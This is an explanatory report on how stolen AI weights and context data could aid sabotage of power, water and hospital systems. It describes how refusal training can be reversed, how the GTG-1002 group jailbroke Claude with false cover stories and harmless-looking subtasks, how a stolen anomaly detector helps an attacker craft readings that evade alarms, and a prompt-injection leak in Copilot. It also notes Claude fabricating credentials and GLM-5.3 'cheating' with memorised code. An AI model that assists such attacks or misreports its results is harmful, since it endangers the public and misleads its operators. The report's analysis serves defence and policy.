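# Theft of AI model weights and context data as a route to sabotage of critical services

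## What are model weights and context data, and how could stealing them lead to sabotage?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Context data is the information an AI system receives or keeps in order to work, such as the questions people type, the documents it searches and the keys that give it access to other systems. Both are computer files that a thief who gets into the right machine can copy. Developers have commercial reasons to prevent such theft. Governments also have reason to prevent it, because a copied model might help somebody attack an electricity grid or a hospital, and copied data might show the attacker how the grid or the hospital works. Such an attack is sabotage, which aims to interrupt a service or damage its equipment, whereas espionage only gathers information.

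### Weights as files

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, turns text into numbers and puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The model's architecture is the plan of those operations, and its weights are the numbers, learned during training, that the operations use. When training ends, the developer saves the weights to disk. Anyone with the files, the architecture and suitable hardware can then run the model, because the calculations are the same whoever owns the computer.

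The size of the files follows from two figures: how many weights (or parameters) the model has, and how many bits the developer uses to store each one. There are eight bits in a byte, so for one trillion parameters at 8 bits each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 8 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte (TB)

That fits on a portable drive. At 16 bits per parameter the same model takes 2 TB, and at 4 bits half a terabyte.

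Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one trillion parameters, and its published files total 958.52 gigabytes, or about 8 bits per parameter, according to Willison (2025) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*. Storing each weight in fewer bits, called quantization, shrinks the files but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) is a 4-bit version of the same model, and the company says it takes about 75 percent less disk space than a 16-bit version. File sizes therefore need not grow as fast as parameter counts. The newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Leung (2026) in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, but its files total only about 1.56 TB, or roughly 4.5 bits per parameter, based on the figure in *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a user-made conversion.

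The Kimi models are open-weight models, which means their developer, Moonshot, has published the weights for anyone to download. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable of their time) private and sell access to the models over the internet. Exfiltration, the copying of data out of a protected system without permission, would give a thief those private weights.

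RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explains why a thief would want the weights in particular. They condense all the work of training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model takes only the architecture and some computing power, which RAND priced in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The architecture is hard to keep secret, since it is compact enough for an engineer to remember, and a thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights. (The price per token flatters the thief a little. It assumes somebody already has enough processors to hold the whole model.)

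RAND expects the size of terabyte weight files to make copying them easier to notice or prevent. But at a steady gigabit per second, an attacker can copy a terabyte in a little over two hours, so size helps only if someone limits or monitors outgoing traffic.

A stolen copy of a model lacks most of the original's safeguards. Developers limit misuse by training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use and banning accounts. The filters, monitoring and bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. Refusal training is part of the weights, so a thief would have to undo it.

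### Context data and where it is kept

A model on its own contains what training put there. To be useful to a water company it also needs the company's information, and that information collects in the deployment environment: the servers, networks, accounts and connected tools with which the model runs for its users. The arrangement differs from one product to the next, but a typical system has these stores:

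- Prompts and attached files go through an application to whichever server runs the model. The application usually keeps the conversation in a database, and an outside provider may hold its own copy for a time.
- Retrieved documents start in the organisation's file store. The AI system often keeps extracts in a search index as well, which amounts to a second copy, possibly with looser access rules.
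- Stored memory consists of notes that an assistant carries from one session to the next, in a database tied to a user or project.
- Logs of inputs, outputs and tool use go to a logging service, which may belong to an outside supplier.
- System instructions, the standing text that precedes every conversation, are part of the application's code or settings.
- Access keys belong in a dedicated vault. They also turn up in configuration files, in source code and on laptops.

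Operators collect some of this data deliberately and for good reason. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, advise operators of industrial sites to log the inputs and outputs of their AI systems so that staff can audit decisions and investigate failures. However, these logs are also worth stealing. The agencies also advise operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially models hosted by an outside party.

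The most sensitive kind of context data is engineering configuration data: network diagrams, asset inventories, logic diagrams, schematics and operating sequences. Model weights can also contain context data. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that if an operator trains a model on its own voltage or pressure readings, the readings may persist in statistical form inside the model, so anyone who copies the weights may also get some of the site's data.

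### The layers of an industrial site

Critical services are those whose loss endangers life or the economy, such as electricity, water, health care, transport and communications. They depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. According to the US standards body NIST, many of the differences between OT and office IT arise because programs running in OT act directly on the physical world. A wrong instruction can damage equipment or put people in danger. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, published by ASD's ACSC, lists hazards that include high voltages, explosions, speeding trains and the chemicals used in water treatment.

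Engineers often draw an industrial site as a stack of layers called the Purdue model. In a water treatment plant, Level 0 is the pumps, valves and sensors. Level 1 is the controllers. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are small rugged computers that read the sensors and switch the pumps according to a stored program, and remote terminal units (RTUs) do similar work at outlying sites such as a reservoir. Operators supervise from Level 2, using supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, which gather readings from many controllers and send commands back, or distributed control systems (DCSs), which coordinate a process within one plant. Their screens are called human-machine interfaces (HMIs). Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, with email, billing and document storage. A well-designed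 site puts a buffer zone between these and the levels below.

According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, the AI at Levels 0 to 3 is typically a narrow predictive model, such as one that flags a failing pump, while language models typically run at Levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the lower levels. An assistant that answers questions about the plant may therefore hold the plant's diagrams on the side of the buffer zone that is easier to break into and steal from.

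### The two stages of an industrial attack

An attacker who gets into a site's network still has much to do before they can control its machinery. For this reason, Assante and Lee (2015) split an industrial attack into two stages in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*.

Assante and Lee's first stage resembles ordinary espionage. The attacker studies the target, gains entry, sets up a way to communicate with the compromised machines, moves through the network and steals information. A supplier's network may work as well as the target's own if it holds project files or has a remote connection to the target. In the second stage, the attacker uses the stolen information to develop an attack for one installation, tests it and carries it out. Development relies mostly on the stolen data and happens away from the site, where the defender can't see it. Testing may require buying the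 same equipment the target uses, and Assante and Lee suggest that governments could watch for unusual purchases.

The second stage is hard because every site is different. Knocking a control system out of service is much easier than producing a chosen physical effect and getting past the safety systems meant to prevent it. Assante and Lee call well-built industrial networks more defensible than office ones, an advantage operators lose when they connect controllers directly to the internet.

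The Havex malware collected data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years, but Assante and Lee found no documented second stage. Stuxnet went through both stages and reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Investigators believe its makers gathered data for years, until they knew the control system at least as well as the engineers on site. Neither campaign needed a stolen AI model, but AI theft could change how much effort such a campaign takes and who can mount one.

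### Two routes from theft to sabotage

Stolen weights would give an attacker skill. To use them for sabotage, the attacker must reach a readable copy, get it out before anyone intervenes, assemble the hardware to run it and remove the model's trained refusals. The model must then be good enough at the relevant work to make a difference, and must help more than an open-weight model or a paid account would have. The attacker must still complete both of Assante and Lee's stages at a real site, including finding information about it.

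Stolen context data would give an attacker knowledge of the target. This route works only if the operator has given the AI system something sensitive and the thief finds it. The data must also be accurate and current, which is more likely for a wiring diagram than for last week's pressure readings. Someone must then understand it well enough to design an attack, find a way into the control network (a stolen key may help), test the attack, and get it past the safety systems and staff. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that gathering operational data in one place for AI lets attackers aim for a more targeted engineering impact. This is a judgement about risk, and they cite no case where it has happened.

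An attacker might combine the two routes by using a stolen model to interpret stolen diagrams. Every step of either route has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps succeeded. In a hypothetical route with seven steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, a single attempt would succeed about 21 percent of the time (0.8 to the seventh power). A chain of individually likely steps can therefore still be unlikely to succeed. RAND notes about its own estimates that when many attackers try, at least one is more likely to succeed.

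### Four acts that are easy to confuse

News reports of "stolen AI" may refer to copied weights, stolen context data, stolen access or distillation. Stolen access means using someone else's account, key or server to run a model without taking its weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of the other model's abilities. RAND includes distillation among its 38 ways of attacking weights. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, makes separate recommendations for distillation and weight theft. Treating them separately seems better, because they leave the provider in different positions.

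| Act | What the thief gets | What the provider can still see | Is the loss reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | The whole model, to run and alter at will | Perhaps the copying; none of the later use | No. The provider cannot recall a copy, though newer models reduce its value |
| Taking context data | Documents, conversations, instructions, sometimes keys | Perhaps the access or download; not what the thief does with the data | In part. The owner can replace keys quickly, but a plant's layout may stay the same for decades |
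| Using stolen access | Use of the model, usually with its safeguards, plus whatever the account can reach | Prompts and outputs, if the model runs on the provider's servers | Mostly. The provider can cancel the key, but the thief keeps any answers |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the original's abilities | The queries, while they last; none of the new model's use | No, though the provider can block further queries |

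An attacker who finds a key in stolen context data can use it to access the model through someone else's account, and can then use that account to distill the model.

### Five classes of attacker

How likely any of this is depends on who is trying. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a Security Level meant to stop it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which come down to people, time and money:

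- OC1: an amateur or one person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000.
- OC2: one capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000.
- OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders, who have less money but are already through the door.
- OC4: a hundred specialists with a state's resources behind them, a year, up to $10 million.
- OC5: a thousand people with skills years ahead of anything public, several years, up to $1 billion.

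The classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency can run operations in several of them. The most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The thief and the saboteur can also be different people. An OC4 team might steal a model's weights for its own government and then lose control of the copy, after which an OC1 amateur with enough hardware could run it.

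## What can a thief do with stolen weights that a paying customer cannot?

A thief who runs a copy of a model on hardware the developer does not control escapes the filters, monitoring and account bans that a paying customer faces, and can change the model by training it further. How much the thief gains depends on what a dishonest customer can already do despite those controls, what the hardware costs, and how good the free alternatives are.

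### Removing the safeguards

Refusal training is the only safeguard that stays in a stolen copy, and it is probably a weak obstacle. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. The institute offers this as a general judgement and gives no figure.

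Anthropic has tried it on somebody else's model. Its researchers altered a copy of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The altered copy refused less and could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. (Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it has an interest in the result.)

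Some open-weight models will attempt cyberattacks with little or no alteration. The testing company Irregular gave GLM-5.3, as released by Z.ai, 13 scenarios that required multi-stage cyberattacks on simulated networks. The model refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused a few of AISI's tasks but complied when the testers asked again.

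All of this evidence comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can test them freely. A stolen frontier model might have more thorough refusal training, but further training changes stolen weights in the same way as open ones, and a thief can try as often as necessary with nobody watching.

A developer could also leave a dangerous ability out of the model. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot both reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models before release. A thief would have to train a missing ability back in, which needs suitable data and probably much more computing power than undoing a refusal. But this protection is hard to combine with selling the same ability to defenders. Anthropic, for example, gives selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model for defensive security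 work, so the ability has to be in the weights.

Further training can also add skills. AISI counts adaptation to specific tasks among the benefits of open weights, and a thief would get the same benefit. In principle, the thief could train a stolen model on the manuals and programs for one manufacturer's industrial controllers. Some providers also let customers train models, but on the provider's servers, where the provider can inspect the training data.

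### Working unseen

The best-documented case of a provider detecting misuse of its model began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed a group using its coding assistant, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

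The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the step from scouting to breaking in, and decided which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

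Claude's refusal training did not prevent this. The operators claimed to be running defensive tests for legitimate security firms, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A customer who lies well can therefore get substantial help with an attack. But the group couldn't disguise the amount of activity. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, and Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its detection tools, which should make similar campaigns harder to run.

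If the group had held the weights, it would not have needed a cover story. Anthropic would have had no requests to notice and no accounts to close, so the victims would have had to discover the intrusions themselves.

Victims would still have had some chance of detecting the group if it had used a stolen copy, because it relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools for testing network security, and those tools leave the same traces on a network whichever model is directing them. A stolen copy would also have made the same mistakes. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.

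Anthropic is the only source for most details of this case. Its report names no victims and includes no technical traces that outsiders could check. The campaign was espionage, and Anthropic reports no attempt to interfere with machinery.

However, the provider's ability to see an attacker's queries may matter more to a saboteur than to a spy, because the site's defenders can't see the design work in Assante and Lee's second stage. An attacker who asks a hosted model to interpret a plant's logic diagrams is showing them to the provider, which may be the only outside party with a chance of noticing the planned attack. Running the model privately removes that chance. It also gives the attacker a tool that nobody can withdraw during the preparation, which is useful if that takes years, as it reportedly did for Stuxnet.

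### Running many copies, and what that costs

To run a large model at a useful speed, all of its weights have to fit in the memory of the processors that do the calculations. Nvidia's H200, a common processor for this purpose, has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and a typical server holds eight of them:

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

A one-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight (1,000 GB) therefore fits on one such server, leaving 128 GB for the text the model is processing.

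Rental prices vary by supplier and from month to month. The table below assumes an illustrative price of $3 per processor per hour. Every cost in the table would double if the price were $6.

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | H200 processors needed | Cost per hour at $3 each | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 GB | 4 | $12 | $8,640 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 8 | $24 | $17,280 |
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 16 | $48 | $34,560 |

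In RAND's classification of attackers, an OC2 operation has a budget of $10,000, enough to rent the eight-processor server for about 17 days. An OC3 operation has $1 million, enough to rent it for almost five years, or to rent a hundred such servers for 17 days. The cost of hardware would therefore stop an amateur but is unlikely to stop a criminal group or a state.

The real cost is higher for two reasons. Developers don't usually publish the size of their closed models, and a model three times as large needs about three times the memory. The thief also needs software to run the model. Open-weight models generally come with this software or work with free programs, but someone who steals only the weights of a closed model may have to write it.

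Once a thief has one copy of the model working, it is easy to add more servers, each running another copy that can handle many conversations at once. A paying customer can also run many sessions in parallel, as GTG-1002 did, but the provider limits the rate of use and may notice the pattern. The thief avoids the provider's limits and monitoring, although a cloud company that rents servers to the thief might still notice the activity.

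Stealing the weights doesn't save a thief money, at least on small jobs. AISI estimates that one long attempt at attacking a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. At the assumed rate, $85 would rent the thief's server for about three and a half hours. A provider spreads its hardware costs over many customers, while a thief with one job also pays for the time the server sits idle.

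The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding by Somala and Emberson that models small enough for consumer graphics processors match frontier performance within a year or less. This makes powerful models easier to host but gives an attacker less reason to steal one.

### Would a free model do just as well?

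Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can already retrain it, run it without being monitored, copy it and keep it forever. The main objection to worrying about stolen weights is that a thief gains very little if the free models are nearly as good as the private ones, and measurements support this objection.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests of general ability into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so the gap looks larger when measured in points than in months.

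AISI tested only cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. Through most of 2025, it had found that open models trailed by 6 to 10 months.

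Others have made similar comparisons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same Z.ai model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, rated attack tasks by how long they take human experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newest figure, which is for GLM-5.3 and dates from October 2026.

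| Source | What it compared | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | General ability and cyber skills | About 6 months in general, about 4 on cyber |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

These figures agree well enough to take seriously, and they mean that everything described so far in this section is available for free with a model about half a year behind the best. Attackers are already using free models. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. A state with its own AI industry also has models close to the best. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*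 puts China's best models about six and a half months behind American ones, so a Chinese agency would gain roughly that much of a lead by stealing an American model.

Half a year is also short by the standards of industrial sabotage. Attackers who expect to spend years on a target could wait for the free model to catch up, unless they need to strike at a particular time, such as during a war.

The average lag between open-weight models and the frontier is a poor guide to moments when the frontier jumps. AISI describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, as among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. A few months can separate complete failure from complete success. GPT-6 Astra got through AISI's newest and best-defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6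 Sol never did, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for that test, as a thief with stolen weights would.

These are also the models that developers are most likely to withhold. Anthropic has not put Mythos Preview on general release, so most people cannot buy access to it, and a thief should be compared with someone who has no equivalent model. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. A theft would end that period early, quite possibly without the defenders knowing.

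However, a withheld model doesn't keep its lead for long. In a test of attacks on the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts. GLM-5.3, released about four months later, succeeded in 50, according to Kumari. This is only one test, and it may overstate GLM-5.3's ability. In a separate exercise, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Irregular found that the model had drawn on memorised code in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, Help Net Security reports. Memorised code could also have helped in the Chrome test, since Chrome's engine is open source too, though Irregular has seen closed models draw on memorised code as well.

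The lag could grow if developers become less willing to publish weights. Ding and Anderson report that, besides the cuts at Tencent and Moonshot, Alibaba released the latest version of its main model without the weights, and China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure. If these policies last, free models may fall further behind in the skills a saboteur wants, and stolen weights would become more valuable. But a single developer could close the gap again by publishing the weights of a strong model.

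Theft also differs from open release in that published weights reach defenders, while stolen weights reach only the thief and whoever the thief shares them with. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to fend off millions, though he may be too optimistic.

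The objection seems right about most attackers and most models. Stolen weights would give a thief a lead of perhaps four to seven months over models that anyone can download, and that lead shrinks from the day of the theft. The lead matters most when the developer has judged the model too dangerous to sell and the thief is ready to use it at once.

### Stealing a utility's own model

There is another kind of model for which no free substitute exists. A water company may run a small anomaly detector, a model trained on months of readings from its own pumps, tanks and flow meters. At each moment the detector works out what every reading should be, given the other readings and the recent past. It then compares these expected values with the actual ones. In a simple version:

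error = average of (actual reading − expected reading)²

If the error exceeds a threshold that the engineers have chosen, the detector raises an alarm.

Suppose an attacker has reached the control network and wants to drain a tank while the operators' screens show that it is full. If the attacker falsifies only the level reading, it no longer matches the flow meter readings, so the detector's error rises and the alarm goes off. To stay hidden, the attacker must falsify several readings so that they fit together well enough to keep the error low. Finding such a set takes trial and error, and every trial on the live system risks detection. If each trial had a 10 percent chance of setting off an alarm that somebody investigates, the chance of getting through 20 trials unnoticed would be about 12 percent (0.9 to the twentieth power).

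An attacker with a copy of the detector and its threshold can run those trials on a laptop, where nobody at the water company sees them. The copy shows the error for each set of readings, so the attacker learns whether each attempt failed and how close it came to passing. The attacker can then go to the live system with readings that have already passed on the copy.

A paying customer might buy the same brand of detector, but not the version that matters, which is trained on this particular plant. Open-weight models are no substitute either, because nobody publishes a model of one town's waterworks. The exception is a supplier that installs the same trained model at many sites. An attacker could then buy that model, or study it at one site, and learn something about all the others.

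A stolen detector is still useful only late in an attack, once the intruder can change readings inside the control network. The copy also goes out of date if engineers retrain the detector or move its threshold, and readings that got past the copy may then be flagged at the plant. Even if the altered readings fool the detector, staff may see the tank itself, customers may call about low pressure, or a separate safety system may shut the pump down regardless of what the screens show.

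The plant's past readings are also worth protecting, because an attacker with a long enough record of them could train a rough imitation of the detector and practise on that instead of the stolen model. The imitation would be less reliable than the original, but the readings are often easier to get than the model file, especially if the company has copied them to its office network for analysis.

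## What does stolen context data reveal about a power grid, water plant or hospital?

Context data can show a thief how a site is built, how its staff run it, and which safeguards prevent a wrong command from causing damage. An attacker needs much of this knowledge to achieve a particular result, such as flooding a chosen tank without the operators noticing.

### Why the attacker has to understand the site

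In their 2017 paper *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi called this knowledge "process comprehension", meaning an understanding of the characteristics and components of a system that keep its service running safely. To find out how much of it an attack requires, they built a small water system from equipment that real utilities use, with two tanks, a controller, a local operator screen, a historian, and an RTU that reported to a remote control room. The attacker's goal was to move water from the first tank into the second until it overflowed, without alerting anyone.

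Even this modest goal required information from several places, because no single device in Green and colleagues' system held all of it. A controller refers to each sensor, pump or valve by an address, called a point. If an attacker copies the control program from an engineer's laptop, comments in the file may identify the point DB1.DBX10.1 as valve number 2. A program copied from the controller itself may have no comments, and the researchers found such a program extremely difficult to analyse without other documents. They describe matching points to equipment as one of the most time-consuming parts of the job.

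The piping diagram revealed details that the control program probably would not have revealed. It showed a second sensor on the first tank, wired straight to the RTU, which could have alerted the remote operators even if the local screen looked normal. It also showed check valves, which physically stop water from flowing the wrong way regardless of what command the controller sends.

Green and colleagues attacked a system they had designed themselves and did not address how an attacker would break into the network. Their work therefore shows what kinds of information an attacker needs, but it provides little evidence of how long a stranger would take to collect it at a full-sized plant.

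### What earlier attackers had to learn

The makers of Stuxnet needed unusually precise knowledge of their target. According to lecture notes from LMU (2026), the malware checked for two particular models of Siemens controller and for motor drives from two manufacturers, running at 807 to 1,210 hertz, the operating range of the centrifuges. It activated only if all the conditions matched. The security researcher Ralph Langner, whose team analysed the malware in 2010, concluded that it was aimed at one unique target. He argues in *To kill a centrifuge* that nobody can understand the attack from its code alone, without the plant's design and process parameters. Its makers must have had those facts before they wrote it. Langner cautions that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

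On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity in western Ukraine by using the utilities' own control software to open circuit breakers at 30 substations, according to Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*. Dragos, an industrial security company, does not consider the malware particularly sophisticated. The preparation was more impressive. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack* reports that reconnaissance began about six months before the attack, which left 225,000 customers without power.

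The attackers also anticipated how staff would respond. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025) describes how they flooded the utilities' telephone system with calls and scheduled an outage of its backup power supply. Despite the attackers' six months of study, engineers restored power in six hours by driving to the substations and operating them by hand.

Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack* argues that network monitoring could have exposed the intruders during those months, while they were still learning. An attacker who steals good documents early can do more of that learning on their own computers, which leaves defenders less time to notice the intrusion. This may be the most important advantage context data gives a saboteur.

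Triton, malware discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, attacked the plant's safety system. Its makers had to learn the unpublished protocol that one manufacturer's safety controllers use to communicate. They reached and reprogrammed the controllers, but some of the controllers then detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malware. Despite all they had learned about the equipment, the attackers didn't know enough to avoid triggering the protection they were trying to disable.

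Criminals can disrupt hospital care by encrypting patient records and booking systems, without understanding how the hospital's physical systems work. But interfering with the air pressure in an isolation ward, the supply of medical oxygen or the switch to backup generators would require the same sort of knowledge as an attack on a water plant: the building's drawings, the list of connected devices, and the procedures staff follow when equipment fails. An AI maintenance assistant for a large hospital might hold all three.

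### Intruders already look for this data

In February 2024, US authorities warned about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese government. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* assesses with high confidence that the group is preparing to disrupt physical services in a crisis. China denies involvement.

In one confirmed intrusion, the group collected diagrams and documentation about SCADA systems, relays and switchgear from a file server, and probably copied them out. At a water utility, apparently the same victim, it spent nine months moving between servers. One of them was next to the control network and held saved connections to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. CISA also found signs that the group had kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years.

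However, the same warning contains evidence that the group does not usually steal diagrams. CISA agrees with industry reports that Volt Typhoon typically steals passwords, studies the network and then stays quiet without taking other data. This suggests that its first priority is to be able to get back in.

The best-known victim is the electricity and water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people. The FBI telephoned the utility on a Friday in November 2023 to say that somebody had probably broken into its network. Investigators traced the intrusion back to February of that year. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* and SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* give slightly different lengths of stay. (From 1 February to Thanksgiving was 295 days, so the longer count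 presumably includes some time after the discovery.)

Dragos, which helped remove the intruders, told SecurityWeek that they were looking for operating procedures for the control systems and data on the grid's physical layout. Investigators found that some data had left the network, but nobody has published a list of it. Dragos says the utility changed its network architecture to remove any advantage the intruders had gained. That is plausible for network diagrams but less convincing for maps and grid layouts, because the power lines presumably haven't moved.

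Littleton's utility is not an obvious target for a foreign state. CBS News reports that it is not a major supplier to the federal government or to a military base, and that federal agents told its general manager it was one of 200 victims. Small utilities may be easier to break into. They may also use the same equipment as larger ones, which would make them useful for practice, though no public evidence shows that practice was the motive.

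More recent intrusions went further into the control systems. Dragos (2026) reports that a group it calls Voltzite, which overlaps with Volt Typhoon, reached engineering workstations at US pipeline operations in 2025. The group extracted configuration files and alarm data, and tried to find out which operating conditions would shut the process down. Dragos now places the group in the second of Assante and Lee's two stages, where an attacker develops an attack for a particular installation. Another group, Azurite, stole network diagrams, alarm data and process information from industrial organisations on several continents.

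A third group, Kamacite, scanned American industrial devices reachable from the internet from March to July 2025. It seemed to be mapping whole control loops, from operator screens to motor drives and meters. Dragos found no sign that the scanning led to a break-in, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*.

Most of these accounts come mainly from Dragos, which sells products that detect such intruders and so benefits if utilities are worried. But CISA's findings, which come from its own and its partners' investigations, support Dragos's main point that some intruders take engineering documents when they find them.

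### How AI systems hold on to data

In December 2025 guidance on using AI in operational technology, CISA, ASD's ACSC and partner agencies distinguish two kinds of data that operators should protect. Engineering configuration data has "enduring value", because a plant's pipes, wiring and logic change slowly. Process measurements, such as voltages, temperatures and flow rates, are more short-lived, but they can still reveal how a system behaves and when people use it.

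Training can blur this distinction, since measurements may persist in a model's weights, though the agencies cite no figure for how much remains.

The basic mechanism is well understood for language models. Training adjusts the weights so that each next word of the training text becomes a little more probable. A passage that appears once among trillions of words usually leaves little trace. If a company trains a model over and over on a few hundred of its own manuals, some passages can become so probable that the model repeats them word for word. The chance of an exact copy is the product of the chances of the individual words. For a 50-word passage:

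- at 99 percent per word, the chance is 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or about 61 percent;
- at 90 percent per word, it is 0.90 to the fiftieth power, or about 0.5 percent.

At a success rate of 0.5 percent, a thief with the weights would need about 200 attempts on average to get a correct answer, and would find it hard to tell which answer was correct without the original document.

In a 2025 paper, *How much do language models memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues estimated that a language model can memorise at most about 3.6 bits of data per parameter. They trained hundreds of small models, using random data to separate memorising from learning general patterns. At that rate, a model with one billion parameters could hold up to 450 megabytes, more than enough for the text of a plant's manuals. A general-purpose model has to share its capacity among trillions of words, so it can keep very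 little of the average document. A model that a utility trains on its own documents is more likely to memorise them. The models in the study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the result may not apply to the numerical models that monitor pumps.

Extracting the data from the weights is usually harder than stealing it directly, because most AI systems also store it as ordinary text. To build a search index, software cuts documents into passages and stores each one with a list of numbers representing its meaning. When someone asks a question, the system finds the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's and adds them to the prompt. A thief who copies the index generally gets the passages too. If the index has looser access rules than the original files, a contractor who is allowed to see the holiday rota but not the emergency shutdown manual could receive a passage from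 the manual.

Stored memory can leak similarly if the system attaches a note from one employee's session to another employee's. Logs can reveal more because they record both the question and every passage the system retrieved to answer it.

An outsider may be able to steal context data without breaking in. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or document that an assistant will later read, and the assistant treats them as instructions from its user. In June 2025 the security company Aim disclosed such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A single email could make Copilot send out data from its context without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. The case shows that such a leak is possible in a widely used product, but not how often such leaks happen.

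### What one water utility's assistant might hold

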